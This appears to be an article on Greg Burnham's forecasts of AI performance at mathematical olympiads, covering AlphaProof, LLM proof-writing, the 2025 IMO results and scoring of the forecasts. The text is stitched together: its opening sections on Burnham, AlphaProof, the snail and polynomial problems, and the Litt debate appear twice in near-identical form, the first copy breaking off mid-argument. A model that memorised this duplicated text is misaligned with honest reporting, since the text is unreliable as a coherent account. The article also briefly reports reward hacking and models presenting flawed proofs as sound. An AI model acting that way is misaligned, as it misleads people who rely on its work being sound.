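# Greg Burnham's forecasts of AI mathematical ability at Epoch AI, 2024–2026

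## Who Greg Burnham is and what Burnham thought AI mathematics lacked

Greg Burnham is a researcher who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that studies where artificial intelligence is heading. The team builds and runs standard tests of AI systems, and Burnham writes about what those systems can and cannot do in mathematics. From 2025 on, Burnham's writing included forecasts, some with probabilities and some looser, about olympiad exams for school students, Epoch's own benchmark FrontierMath, and research problems that no mathematician has solved.

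Burnham wrote on a personal blog, Lemmata, and in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. Posts in the newsletter give the writer's views and not necessarily Epoch's, so the probabilities in Burnham's posts are Burnham's own. Lemmata dealt mostly with large language models (LLMs) that had further training on reasoning tasks. LLMs are general-purpose systems that read and write text.

Burnham's forecasts were based on the view that the AI systems of 2024 and early 2025 could carry out long or standard arguments but showed almost no sign of having new ideas. Much of the evidence for this view came from a single exam.

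### The olympiad and AlphaProof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Each country sends up to six, who work alone on six problems (P1 to P6) over two days, with four and a half hours for three problems each day. The first problem of each day (P1, P4) is usually easy and the last (P3, P6) hard, though most school students could not solve even the easy ones. Contestants write proofs in ordinary language. Human experts mark each proof out of 7 and give partial credit sparingly. A correct numerical answer without a proof earns at most 1 point.

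Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze, so the score needed for a medal depends on how the human contestants did. In three of the ten years before 2025, four full solutions were enough for gold; in the other seven it took five. In a preview of the 2025 contest for Epoch AI, Burnham called medals "a fickle metric" for this reason. Different problems are hard for people and AI systems, so an AI system could win gold in a year whose problems happened to suit it, without having gained any new ability.

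Google DeepMind set the baseline in July 2024, when *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser 2024) reported that two of the company's systems had together solved four of that year's problems. AlphaProof solved P1, P2 and P6, and AlphaGeometry 2, which specializes in Euclidean geometry, solved P4. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every line. Its design comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, and it treats a proof as a game in which each move is a new line of Lean. A neural network estimates which next lines are promising, a tree search follows those lines several moves ahead, and the system wins if the Lean checker accepts the finished proof. The network learns from these wins to propose good moves more often, a process called reinforcement learning,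 or training by reward. To supply enough games, DeepMind used a language model to translate a large stock of ordinary problems into Lean. Training continued during the contest. AlphaProof generated variations of each contest problem, tried to prove them, and learned from each success until it could prove the original. When a problem asked for a number, a language model proposed candidates and AlphaProof tried to prove or refute each one.

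People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof, and the system ran for days, while students had hours. Kevin Buzzard, replying to Wieser, asked with a smile whether one can claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem. Burnham did not count the extra time against AlphaProof. He cared more about whether an AI system could solve such problems at all, since ordinary engineering usually makes a system faster later.

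### A grind and a snail

Burnham's reservations were about how AlphaProof solved its hardest problem. Only five contestants got full marks on P6. It concerns functions f that take rational numbers to rational numbers and satisfy, for every x and y, at least one of two equations:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

Contestants had to show that one limit on the number of different values of f(r) + f(−r) holds for every such f, and to find the smallest such limit, which is 2.

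A human solver reaches the answer by proving general facts about f, including that it never takes the same value twice, that f(0) = 0, and that f(−f(−x)) = x for every x. The last fact means that −f(−x) is the inverse of f, so the quantity in the problem is the difference between f and its inverse. The solver then has to show that this difference takes at most one value besides zero, and to find a function for which it takes that second value. The proof has many steps, and the "or" makes each one fiddly, but the solver learns something more about these functions at every step.

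AlphaProof's proof has hardly any of this. It applies the given property repeatedly, splits into cases, and works through every case in a very long list. Lean guarantees that the logic holds. The organisers' guide for graders has seven solutions to P6, and Burnham found that none looks like AlphaProof's.

Burnham calls this a "grind it out" solution. In the preview for Epoch AI, Burnham argued that it probably does not represent an important ability, because most mathematicians would suspect that such reasoning is a dead end on most interesting problems. A proof by exhaustion also shows that a statement is true without giving much idea why. Burnham guessed that AI systems produce such proofs because they earn the same reward for any valid proof, and so have no incentive to look for an illuminating one when a tedious one is easier to find. Burnham even wondered whether AlphaGo's "move 37"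 in the game of Go, which many people saw as creative, had relied more on brute force than anyone realised.

P5 was the opposite case. A snail called Turbo wants to cross a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and the last hides one monster, and no column holds more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, it goes back to the top row and starts again, remembering where the monster was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees Turbo gets across.

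The answer is 3, whereas trying the columns one at a time could take 2023 attempts. Turbo spends the first attempt walking along the second row until it meets that row's monster. The rest of that monster's column must be safe, and Turbo can enter it at the third row by going round the monster on the left or the right. The third row has only one monster, so at most one of these two detours can fail. If the first monster is in an end column, Turbo can go round it on only one side and needs a different path, a staircase down the diagonal. Two attempts cannot guarantee success, since there may be a monster in the first cell Turbo enters in the second row and another in the first cell it enters in the third.

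Nothing in the olympiad syllabus suggests this solution, so the solver has to experiment with the board until they see that finding a monster is useful. Burnham separated three things that make olympiad problems hard: abstraction (deriving general truths about the subject), depth (the number of steps) and creativity (coming up with something new, not just applying background knowledge). AlphaProof showed that P6 can be solved through depth alone. Burnham judged that P5 and the hard P3 could not be solved this way, and AlphaProof solved neither.

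The difficulty of writing P5 in Lean is a weak explanation for the failure on it. A "strategy" in Lean has to become a function from everything Turbo has learned so far to the next path, and DeepMind's team reportedly needed more than a day just to formalise the statement. But LLMs that work in ordinary language failed too. Burnham gave P5 to o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, 100 times and got no correct solution. This doesn't establish that a lack of creativity was the cause, because Burnham has also suspected that models are weak at spatial reasoning, and P5 is about paths on a grid.

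In the 2024 P2, the task is to find the positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. AlphaProof found the trick, which is to look at remainders on division by ab + 1, and used it much as a person would. Burnham counted this as neither a grind nor especially creative, since it took careful use of known methods, and a fair amount of what people call mathematical skill lies between the two.

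Burnham admitted that grinds have a "know it when you see it" character and proposed the graders' guide as a check. An AI solution that is not in the guide is probably uninteresting, because the organisers try hard to find every angle beforehand. But Burnham conceded that a brilliant new idea would also be missing from the guide, so someone still has to read the proof and judge it.

### The step that models kept missing

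LLMs were weaker than AlphaProof at olympiad problems. They were usually tested on the USAMO, the US national olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO and is about as hard. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), expert graders marked several models' full solutions to the 2025 USAMO within hours of the problems' release. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25%, and every other model scored under 5%.

By that spring the best models could solve the two easy problems and nothing harder. In *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, a Lemmata post, Burnham looked for the easiest problem, by human standards, that they still could not solve. The post appeared after OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the models Burnham tried, in April 2025, and before Google announced in May that a new system had solved the problem Burnham chose.

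That problem was the medium-difficulty P2. A polynomial P of degree n has real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task was to prove that P has a non-real root.

Most human solutions begin by reducing the problem to the case n = k + 1. Suppose that case is proved, and suppose some P of degree greater than k + 1 had only real roots. Let Q be a polynomial whose roots are exactly k + 1 of P's roots. Any polynomial that divides Q also divides P, so Q satisfies all the conditions of the problem. Q must then have a nonreal root, which is a contradiction because all of Q's roots are roots of P.

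The step helps because Q has only k + 1 divisors of degree k, up to a constant factor, each leaving out one root. Each divisor must have a zero coefficient in one of the k − 1 middle positions, since its first and last coefficients are nonzero. Two divisors must therefore have a zero in the same position. A short calculation then produces a polynomial with distinct, nonzero real roots and two neighbouring zero coefficients, but no such polynomial exists.

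The reduction to n = k + 1 is the modest part of this, and Burnham described it as the kind of observation that comes up all the time in an algebra class. Yet none of the models on MathArena, a site that publishes graded attempts at competition problems, had made it. Burnham sampled Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high dozens more times without success, then asked them only to list as many observations about the problem as they could. They listed many, but never this one. When Burnham stated the step and asked o4-mini-high whether it made sense, the model correctly explained why it did.

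The models could follow the step but not find it, and Burnham's explanation was that developers had not really trained them to prove things. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easy to compute when a problem has a short answer, since a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Proofs are much harder to score. A developer could train a second model to imitate human graders, but the first model might then learn to earn rewards with confident but unsound proofs, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave that risk as its reason for not using such grading models to train its R1 model. Burnham suggested that a model may not pick up a habit of reasoning that never earns a reward, even after seeing it many times in textbooks.

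Burnham acknowledged that the step might be harder than it looks, since its use only becomes clear further into the problem. In that case, missing it would be little evidence about a model's grasp of the basics. Burnham also acknowledged that a better prompt or more samples might have led a model to find the step, and asked readers to show this if they could. A single problem is also limited evidence for a claim about how models learn.

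If the explanation was right, though, the gap could close quickly, because developers could change the training that caused it. Burnham had already run a test that hinted at how, for another Lemmata post, *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader*. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted twelve olympiad problems and presented six flawed proofs as sound. When asked in a fresh session to review those six, it found significant gaps in four. OpenAI's o3-mini-high caught only one of its own six in the same test. A model that can tell good proofs from bad might serve as the grader that training lacked.

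The gap on this problem closed within weeks. The system in Google's May announcement was Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Burnham accepted in the preview for Epoch AI that medium problems of this style were now probably within reach of LLMs. The success does not show that Burnham was right about the cause of the gap. But it led Burnham to soften the complaint that LLMs were poor at proofs, while keeping the complaint that no AI system was creative. The probabilities Burnham published before the 2025 IMO depend on this distinction.

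### Is grinding a skill?

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, questioned how important the distinction is when he was a guest on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, in an episode dated 29 January 2026. Burnham suggested that if an AI system settles an open question through a long grind, with no apparent new idea, the proof does not seem relevant to forecasting capabilities. Litt disagreed, at least for problems that people had seriously tried to solve: "The ability to grind is a valuable skill as a mathematician." In the unedited recording, he added that solving a hard problem this way is "signal".

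Litt's example was the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof relies on a computer to check many cases. Some mathematicians are unimpressed by it for that reason, and Litt thinks they are wrong. Mathematicians tend to stop admiring a skill once a machine has it, and Litt also pointed out that many great mathematicians of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries excelled at doing by hand what a schoolchild's calculator does now.

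Burnham agreed that grinding is fair play for doing mathematics but maintained the narrower point about forecasting, citing AlphaProof's "boring" proof of P6 as an example. In the recording, this comes across more as a question than a thesis. Litt partly agreed. In Epoch AI's edited transcript, Litt says that nothing will come out of a grind solution to P6, and contrasts it with a result on finite fields that introduced the "polynomial method", a technique used in many later papers. Litt suggested judging a proof's novelty by waiting five years and counting the results that use its ideas.

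I think Litt's objection does some damage all the same.

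## Who Greg Burnham is and what Burnham thought AI mathematics lacked

Greg Burnham is a researcher at Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that studies where artificial intelligence is heading. Burnham leads its benchmarking team, which builds and runs standard tests of AI systems, and writes about what those systems can and cannot do in mathematics. From 2025 on, this writing included forecasts of how AI would do on olympiad exams for school students, Epoch's own benchmark FrontierMath, and unsolved research problems. Some of the forecasts gave probabilities, while others were looser.

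Burnham published partly on a personal blog, Lemmata, and partly in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. Posts in the newsletter give their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch's, so the probabilities in Burnham's posts are Burnham's own. Lemmata dealt mostly with large language models (LLMs) that developers had trained further on reasoning tasks. LLMs are general-purpose systems that read and write text.

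Burnham thought the AI systems of 2024 and early 2025 could carry out long or standard arguments but showed almost no sign of having new ideas. This view underlies the forecasts, and much of the evidence for it came from a single exam.

### The olympiad and AlphaProof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Each country sends up to six, who work alone on three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. The problems are numbered P1 to P6. The first problem each day (P1, P4) is usually easy and the last (P3, P6) hard, though most school students could not solve even the easy ones. Contestants write proofs in ordinary language. Human experts mark each proof out of 7 and give partial credit sparingly. A correct numerical answer without a proof earns at most 1 point.

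Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze, so the score needed for a medal depends on how the human contestants did. Gold required five full solutions in seven of the ten years before 2025 and four in the other three. In a preview of the 2025 contest for Epoch AI, Burnham called medals "a fickle metric" for this reason. People and machines find different problems hard, so an AI system could win gold without any new abilities in a year whose problems happened to suit it.

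The baseline is Google DeepMind's July 2024 result on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, announced that AlphaProof had solved P1, P2 and P6, and that AlphaGeometry 2, a system specialized for Euclidean geometry, had solved P4. The four full solutions earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every line. Its design comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, and it treats a proof as a game in which each move is a new line of Lean. A neural network estimates which next lines are promising, a tree search follows them several moves ahead, and the system wins if the Lean checker accepts the finished proof. Through reinforcement learning, or training by reward, each win makes the network more likely to propose good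 moves. To supply enough games, DeepMind had a language model translate a large stock of ordinary problems into Lean. AlphaProof kept training during the contest by generating variations of a problem, trying to prove them, and learning from each success until it could prove the original. When the answer was a number, a language model proposed candidates and AlphaProof tried to prove or refute each one.

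People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof, and the system ran for days where students had hours. Kevin Buzzard, replying to Wieser, asked with a smile whether one can claim a silver medal after taking three days over one problem. Burnham did not hold the time against AlphaProof. He cared about whether an AI system could solve such problems at all, since ordinary engineering can usually make a system faster later.

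### A grind and a snail

Burnham's reservations were about how AlphaProof solved its hardest problem. Only five contestants got full marks on P6. It concerns functions f that take rational numbers to rational numbers and satisfy, for every x and y, at least one of two equations:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

Contestants had to show that a single limit on the number of different values of f(r) + f(−r) holds for every such f, and to find the smallest such limit, which is 2.

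A human solver reaches the answer by building up general facts about f. It never takes the same value twice, f(0) = 0, and f(−f(−x)) = x for every x. The last fact means that −f(−x) is the inverse of f, so the quantity in the problem is the difference between f and its inverse. The solver then has to show that this difference takes at most one value besides zero, and to find a function for which it takes a nonzero value. There are many steps, and the "or" makes each one fiddly, but the solver learns something more about these functions from each one.

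AlphaProof's proof has hardly any of this. It applies the given property repeatedly, splits into cases, and works through every case in a very long list. Lean guarantees that the logic holds. Burnham found that none of the seven solutions to P6 in the organisers' guide for graders looks like AlphaProof's.

Burnham calls this a "grind it out" solution. In the preview for Epoch AI, Burnham argued that producing such solutions is probably not an important ability, because most mathematicians would suspect that this kind of reasoning is a dead end on most interesting problems. A proof by exhaustion also shows that a statement is true without giving much idea why. Burnham guessed that the reward was the cause, since a system that earns the same reward for any valid proof has no incentive to look for an illuminating one if a tedious one is easier to find. Burnham also wondered whether AlphaGo's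 famous "move 37" in the game of Go, which many people saw as a sign of machine creativity, relied more on brute force than anyone realised.

P5 was the opposite case. A snail called Turbo wants to cross a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and the last hides one monster, and no column holds more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, it returns to the top row and starts again, remembering where the monster was. How many attempts does Turbo need to be certain of getting across?

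Trying the columns one at a time could take 2023 attempts, but the answer is 3. On the first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until it meets that row's monster. The rest of that monster's column must be safe, and Turbo can enter it at the third row by going around the monster on the left or the right. The third row has only one monster, so at most one of these detours can fail. If the first monster is in an end column, Turbo can go around it on only one side and needs a different path, a staircase down the diagonal. Two attempts cannot guarantee success, because there may be a monster in the first cell Turbo enters in the second row and another in the first cell it enters in the third.

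Nothing in the olympiad syllabus suggests this solution. The solver has to play with the board until they see that finding a monster helps. Burnham separated three things that make olympiad problems hard: abstraction (deriving general truths about the subject), depth (the number of steps) and creativity (coming up with something new rather than just applying background knowledge). AlphaProof showed that depth alone was enough to solve P6. Burnham judged that P5 and the hard P3 could not be solved this way, and AlphaProof solved neither.

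P5 is awkward to write in Lean, where a "strategy" has to become a function from everything Turbo has learned so far to the next path. DeepMind's team reportedly needed more than a day to formalise the statement. This difficulty is a poor explanation for the failure on P5, though, because LLMs work in ordinary language and also failed. Burnham gave the problem to o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, 100 times and got no correct solution. That result does not show that a lack of creativity was the cause, since Burnham has also suspected that models are weak at spatial reasoning, and P5 involves paths on a grid.

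Some solutions fit neither label. The task in the 2024 P2 is to find all positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. The trick is to consider remainders on division by ab + 1, and AlphaProof found it and used it much as a person would. Burnham counted this as neither a grind nor especially creative, because it took careful use of known methods, as does a fair amount of what people call mathematical skill.

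Burnham admitted that grinds have a "know it when you see it" character and proposed the graders' guide as a check. An AI solution that is not in the guide is probably uninteresting, because the organisers try hard to find every approach beforehand. But Burnham conceded that a brilliant new idea would also be missing from the guide, so someone still has to read the proof and judge it.

### The step that models kept missing

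LLMs were behind AlphaProof. They were usually tested on the USAMO, the US national olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO and is about as difficult. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), expert graders marked several models' full solutions to the 2025 USAMO within hours of the problems' release. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25%, and every other model scored under 5%.

Later that spring the best models could solve the two easy problems but nothing harder. In *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, a Lemmata post, Burnham looked for the easiest problem, by human standards, that they still could not solve. The post appeared after OpenAI's April 2025 release of o3 and o4-mini, which Burnham tried, and before Google announced in May that a new system had solved the problem Burnham chose.

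That problem was the medium-difficulty P2. It concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

Most human solutions begin by reducing the problem to the case n = k + 1. Suppose that case has been proved, but some P of higher degree has only real roots. Let Q be the polynomial whose roots are any k + 1 of P's roots. Every divisor of Q also divides P, so Q satisfies all the conditions of the problem. By the n = k + 1 case, Q has a nonreal root, which is a contradiction because all of Q's roots are roots of P.

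The step helps because Q has so few divisors of degree k. Each leaves out one root of Q, so there are k + 1 of them up to a constant factor. Each must have a zero coefficient, and since the first and last coefficients cannot be zero, it must be in one of the k − 1 middle positions. Two divisors must therefore have a zero in the same position. A short calculation then produces a polynomial with distinct, nonzero real roots and two neighbouring zero coefficients, but no such polynomial exists.

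Burnham described the reduction to n = k + 1, the modest part of this, as the kind of observation that turns up all the time in an algebra class. Yet none of the models on MathArena, a site that publishes graded attempts at competition problems, had made that observation. Burnham sampled Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high dozens more times without success, then asked them only to list as many observations about the problem as they could. They listed plenty, but they never included this one. When Burnham spelled out the step and asked o4-mini-high whether it made sense, the model correctly explained why it did.

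The models could follow the step but could not find it. Burnham thought this was because developers had not really trained them to prove things. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easy to compute when a problem has a short answer (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Proofs are much harder to score. A developer could train a second model to imitate human graders, but the first model might then learn to get high scores with confident but unsound proofs, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave that risk as its reason for not using such grading models to train its R1 model. Burnham suggested that a model may not learn a habit of reasoning that never earns a reward, even if it appears many times in textbooks.

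Burnham acknowledged that the step might be harder than it looks, because its use only becomes clear further into the problem. In that case, a model's failure to find it would be weak evidence about its grasp of the basics. Burnham also acknowledged that a better prompt or more samples might have led a model to find the step, and asked readers to show this if they could. A single problem is also limited evidence for a claim about how models learn.

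If the explanation was right, though, the gap could close quickly, because it came from the training, which developers could change. Burnham already had a hint that a model might be able to tell good proofs from bad, and so serve as the grader that training lacked. For *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader*, another Lemmata post, Burnham had Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt twelve olympiad problems, and it presented six flawed proofs as sound. When Burnham had it review those six in fresh sessions, it found significant gaps in four. In the same test, OpenAI's o3-mini-high caught only one of its own six flawed proofs.

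The gap on this problem closed within weeks. The system in Google's May announcement was Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Burnham accepted in the preview for Epoch AI that medium problems of this style were now probably within reach of LLMs. Deep Think's success does not show that Burnham was right about what had caused the gap. Burnham softened the complaint that LLMs were poor at proofs but kept the complaint that no AI system was creative. The probabilities Burnham published before the 2025 IMO depend on treating these two complaints differently.

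### Is grinding a skill?

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, questioned how much the distinction matters as a guest on the 29 January 2026 episode of Epoch AI's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*. Burnham described an AI system settling an open question by a long grind with no apparent new idea, and suggested that such a proof does not seem relevant to forecasting capabilities. Litt disagreed, at least for problems that had already received some serious attention: "The ability to grind is a valuable skill as a mathematician." In the unedited transcript, he adds that solving a hard problem this way is "signal".

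Litt's example was the four colour theorem, by which four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof relies on a computer to check many cases. Some mathematicians are unimpressed by it for that reason, and Litt thinks they are wrong. Litt also pointed out that many great mathematicians of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries excelled at doing calculations by hand that a schoolchild's calculator does now.

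Burnham agreed that grinding is a legitimate way to do mathematics but maintained the narrower point about forecasting, citing AlphaProof's "boring" proof of P6 as an example. In the unedited version, Burnham seems to be asking a question more than stating a thesis. Litt partly agreed. In Epoch AI's edited transcript, Litt says that nothing will come out of a grind solution to P6, and contrasts it with a result on finite fields that introduced the "polynomial method", which has since been hugely influential. Litt suggested judging a proof's novelty by waiting five years and counting the new results that use its ideas.

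The objection still somewhat weakens Burnham's argument. Burnham had appealed to what most mathematicians would suspect about grinding, and Litt is a mathematician who values it. Burnham's view that AlphaProof's grind on P6 says little about the future also assumes that few worthwhile problems would yield to a longer grind, and a machine can keep grinding for as long as someone pays for the computing. Litt told Burnham it was unclear how much low-hanging fruit mathematics has left.

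## Olympiad forecasts and results

The 2025 IMO took place in Australia on 15 and 16 July. Shortly beforehand, in the preview for Epoch AI, Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold and a 5% chance of "impressing us with its creativity". Burnham also gave a 60% chance to at least one LLM solving three problems and thus winning "either a bronze or silver medal", and a 5% chance to an LLM finding a creative solution or solving Problem 3 or Problem 6.

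### The reasoning behind the numbers

Both problems that AlphaProof missed in 2024 were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, which tends to require less background knowledge and more invention. Eight of the previous ten IMOs had at least one hard combinatorics problem, so Burnham expected one in 2025. But only three of the ten had two combinatorics problems as hard as the 2024 snail problem. If the 2025 exam had one or none, AlphaProof could win gold by grinding through everything else, especially if there was a lot of geometry, which AlphaGeometry 2 handled. Almost all of the 70% came from this scenario, and Burnham wrote in advance that such a medal would be little evidence of new abilities. The 5% was for AlphaProof solving a problem that could not be solved by grinding.

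Both figures were conditional on Google releasing AlphaProof's results. Google had said little about the system for a year, and Burnham suspected that it might publish only an impressive score. He wasn't sure how to allow for this. The figures were really estimates for the best system of this kind that Google had, released or not, so they were probably too low as conditional estimates.

Burnham's reference point for LLMs was the 2025 USAMO, where the best models had solved only the two easy problems until Google's Deep Think also solved P2, a medium problem. A few models occasionally scored about one point out of seven on the harder problems, but Burnham thought they got those points by chance. An LLM might solve four problems at the IMO if both medium problems were like that P2, but only two if both were more like the snail problem.

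The last 5% reflected how little evidence Burnham had seen of LLMs being creative or solving hard olympiad problems. He would have been surprised to see either so soon, and added "Maybe next year". He allowed that an LLM might solve a problem using obscure knowledge, because LLMs have read nearly everything. On the USAMO's P3, they had recognised a connection to a topic called Gabriel graphs but still hadn't solved the problem.

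Any five of the six problems include P3 or P6, so this last forecast implies that Burnham also gave an LLM at most a 5% chance of solving five, the number usually needed for gold.

### Five problems out of six

Two LLMs, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google's Deep Think, each solved P1 to P5, for 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the IMO certified Google's score, while former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, cautioned that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used, as Scientific American reported in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Burnham's forecasts set no conditions about methods, so Google's certified score settles the ones about LLMs.

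Burnham judged the difficulty of the problems using the MOHS ratings of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, rates problems in steps of 5. A 5 is the easiest problem that could appear at the IMO, a 25 is a typical medium problem, and a 40 is too hard for a medium slot. The scale runs to 60, but the practical maximum is 50 ("brutal"), for problems that perhaps five contestants or fewer solve. The ratings assume a well-trained student, and tedious details count towards difficulty. Chen stresses that the ratings are personal opinions and tells readers not to take them seriously.

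In August, Burnham gave the 2025 ratings in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) and judged how the two LLMs had handled each problem.

| Problem | Subject | MOHS | What the LLMs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it, with a lot of algebra in place of a short geometric argument |
| P2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through it |
| P3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it the way people do |
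| P4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it the way people do |
| P5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it the way people do |
| P6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

This exam was unusual. Since 2000, the only other contest with five or more problems rated 25 or below was in 2001, and only two earlier problems were rated 50.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

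| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold | 70% | No result released | None |
| AlphaProof shows creativity | 5% | No result released | None |
| An LLM solves three problems | 60% | Two LLMs solved five | 0.16 or 0.36 |
| An LLM is creative, or solves P3 or P6 | 5% | Two LLMs solved P3 | 0.9025 |

The AlphaProof forecasts have no score because their condition was apparently never met. Luong and Lockhart (2025), who announced Google's result, credited Deep Think. Harmonic's system, which also writes formal proofs, solved the same five problems and can partly substitute for AlphaProof, since Burnham had said that the reasoning about AlphaProof broadly applied to any system built to write formal proofs. With that substitution, the 70% forecast would score 0.09, and the 5% forecast would score 0.0025 if Burnham was right that none of the five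 problems needed creativity. The exam also fitted the scenario behind the 70% forecast, because it had one hard combinatorics problem and five others that a formal system could solve. However, Harmonic's result doesn't make the forecasts correct, because they were about Google's system.

The 60% forecast scores 0.16 if "gets 3 IMO problems" means at least three, and 0.36 if the prediction includes the bronze or silver medal. "At least three" seems the fairer reading to me, since Burnham was asking how far LLMs had progressed at proofs.

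 The mention of medals does show, though, that Burnham did not expect an LLM to solve five.

The final 5% forecast is a clear miss as worded, and its score of 0.9025 is close to the worst possible. In Burnham's defence, P3 was unusually easy. More than 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any P3 in the previous ten years. But an easy P3 or P6 is not so rare. In Chen's ratings for 2000 to 2024, at least one of the two is rated 25 or less in three of the 25 years, and 30 or less in six. Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30, so there was roughly a one in four chance that P3 or P6 would be no harder than that, by these ratings. A forecast of 5% makes sense only if the best LLM had about a one in five chance of solving such a problem and almost no chance of solving anything harder. Burnham could have given 10% or 15% without changing his view of what LLMs could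 do.

### Reliability or a new ability

In August, Burnham argued that the gold medals gave little information about progress in capabilities. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. All five were also easier than P6 from 2024, which AlphaProof solved and which is rated 40 for difficulty, so the results couldn't show whether LLMs had caught up with AlphaProof.

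Public models had come fairly close too. MathArena gave Gemini 2.5 Pro four attempts at each problem. For each attempt, the model wrote 32 drafts and chose one through a knockout contest that it judged itself. It solved P3 and earned substantial partial credit on P4 and P5. Later work supports Burnham's suspicion that public models already had much of the ability. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration that public models of the time could reach gold level inside a loop that checks and refines their proofs.

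Burnham also read the proofs. P3 concerns functions f from positive integers to positive integers for which f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. The task is to find the smallest c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n. Setting a and b both equal to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Trying primes next shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, no odd prime r can divide f(n), because setting a = n and b = r would make r a divisor of rⁿ − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is a power of 2. A little more work shows that f(n) ≤ 4n and gives an example where f(n) = 4n for some n, so c = 4. Both LLMs took this route, in which the obvious step works at each stage.

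P1 went differently. In this problem, n lines must cover a triangular array of points with n points along each side, and the question is how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning parallel to none of the triangle's sides. When n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves the same problem with a smaller triangle, so only n = 3 needs real analysis. Chen's solution makes this reduction in a sentence, whereas the LLMs used paragraphs of algebra. Burnham took this as another sign of weak spatial intuition, which he guessed the models had overcome by thinking for longer.

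P6 asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and column of a 2025 by 2025 grid. The naive answer is 4048, but the correct answer is 2112. Burnham thought the problem needed abstraction, creativity and depth at once, and he would have learned more from a somewhat easier problem of the same kind.

The models' reliability did impress Burnham. Each model had one submission per problem, and neither left a logical gap in its five proofs, which no computer could check automatically. An OpenAI researcher also said that its model knew it had no correct answer to P6. Burnham thought such reliability mattered outside mathematics, wherever people can recognise good work but cannot easily automate the checking.

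This could be read as explaining away a missed forecast. After OpenAI's announcement, one forum commenter quoted the 5% and called the result entirely unexpected, and others replied that P3 had been easy. Burnham wrote on X that July that he was "pretty happy" with how the predictions were holding up, but that he had not expected LLMs to improve at proofs so soon. The August post does not return to the probabilities. Its tone also differs from that of the preview, which had said that an LLM solving P3 or P6 would be, at a minimum, a leap forward in writing proofs.

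The suspicion is only partly fair. Before anyone had seen the problems, Burnham wrote that medals were a poor measure and that readers should look at the individual solutions. No LLM solved the one problem that clearly needed creativity. Burnham's mistake was to judge a problem's difficulty by its position on the exam, and the forecast remains flawed even if the August analysis is right about the problems.

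A weakness of the analysis is that MOHS ratings measure difficulty for people. Burnham had argued in the preview that people and AI systems find different problems hard, and P1 is an example. It had the lowest rating on the exam, yet no public model solved it on MathArena. Solving it was therefore new for LLMs, even if all that was new was their persistence.

### The 2026 exams

In January 2026, Litt told Burnham on Epoch AI's podcast that basically every frontier model had a gold on the last IMO. Burnham seems not to have published probabilities for that year's olympiads, so "maybe next year" is the closest thing to a forecast. It is too vague to score, but the results are relevant to it.

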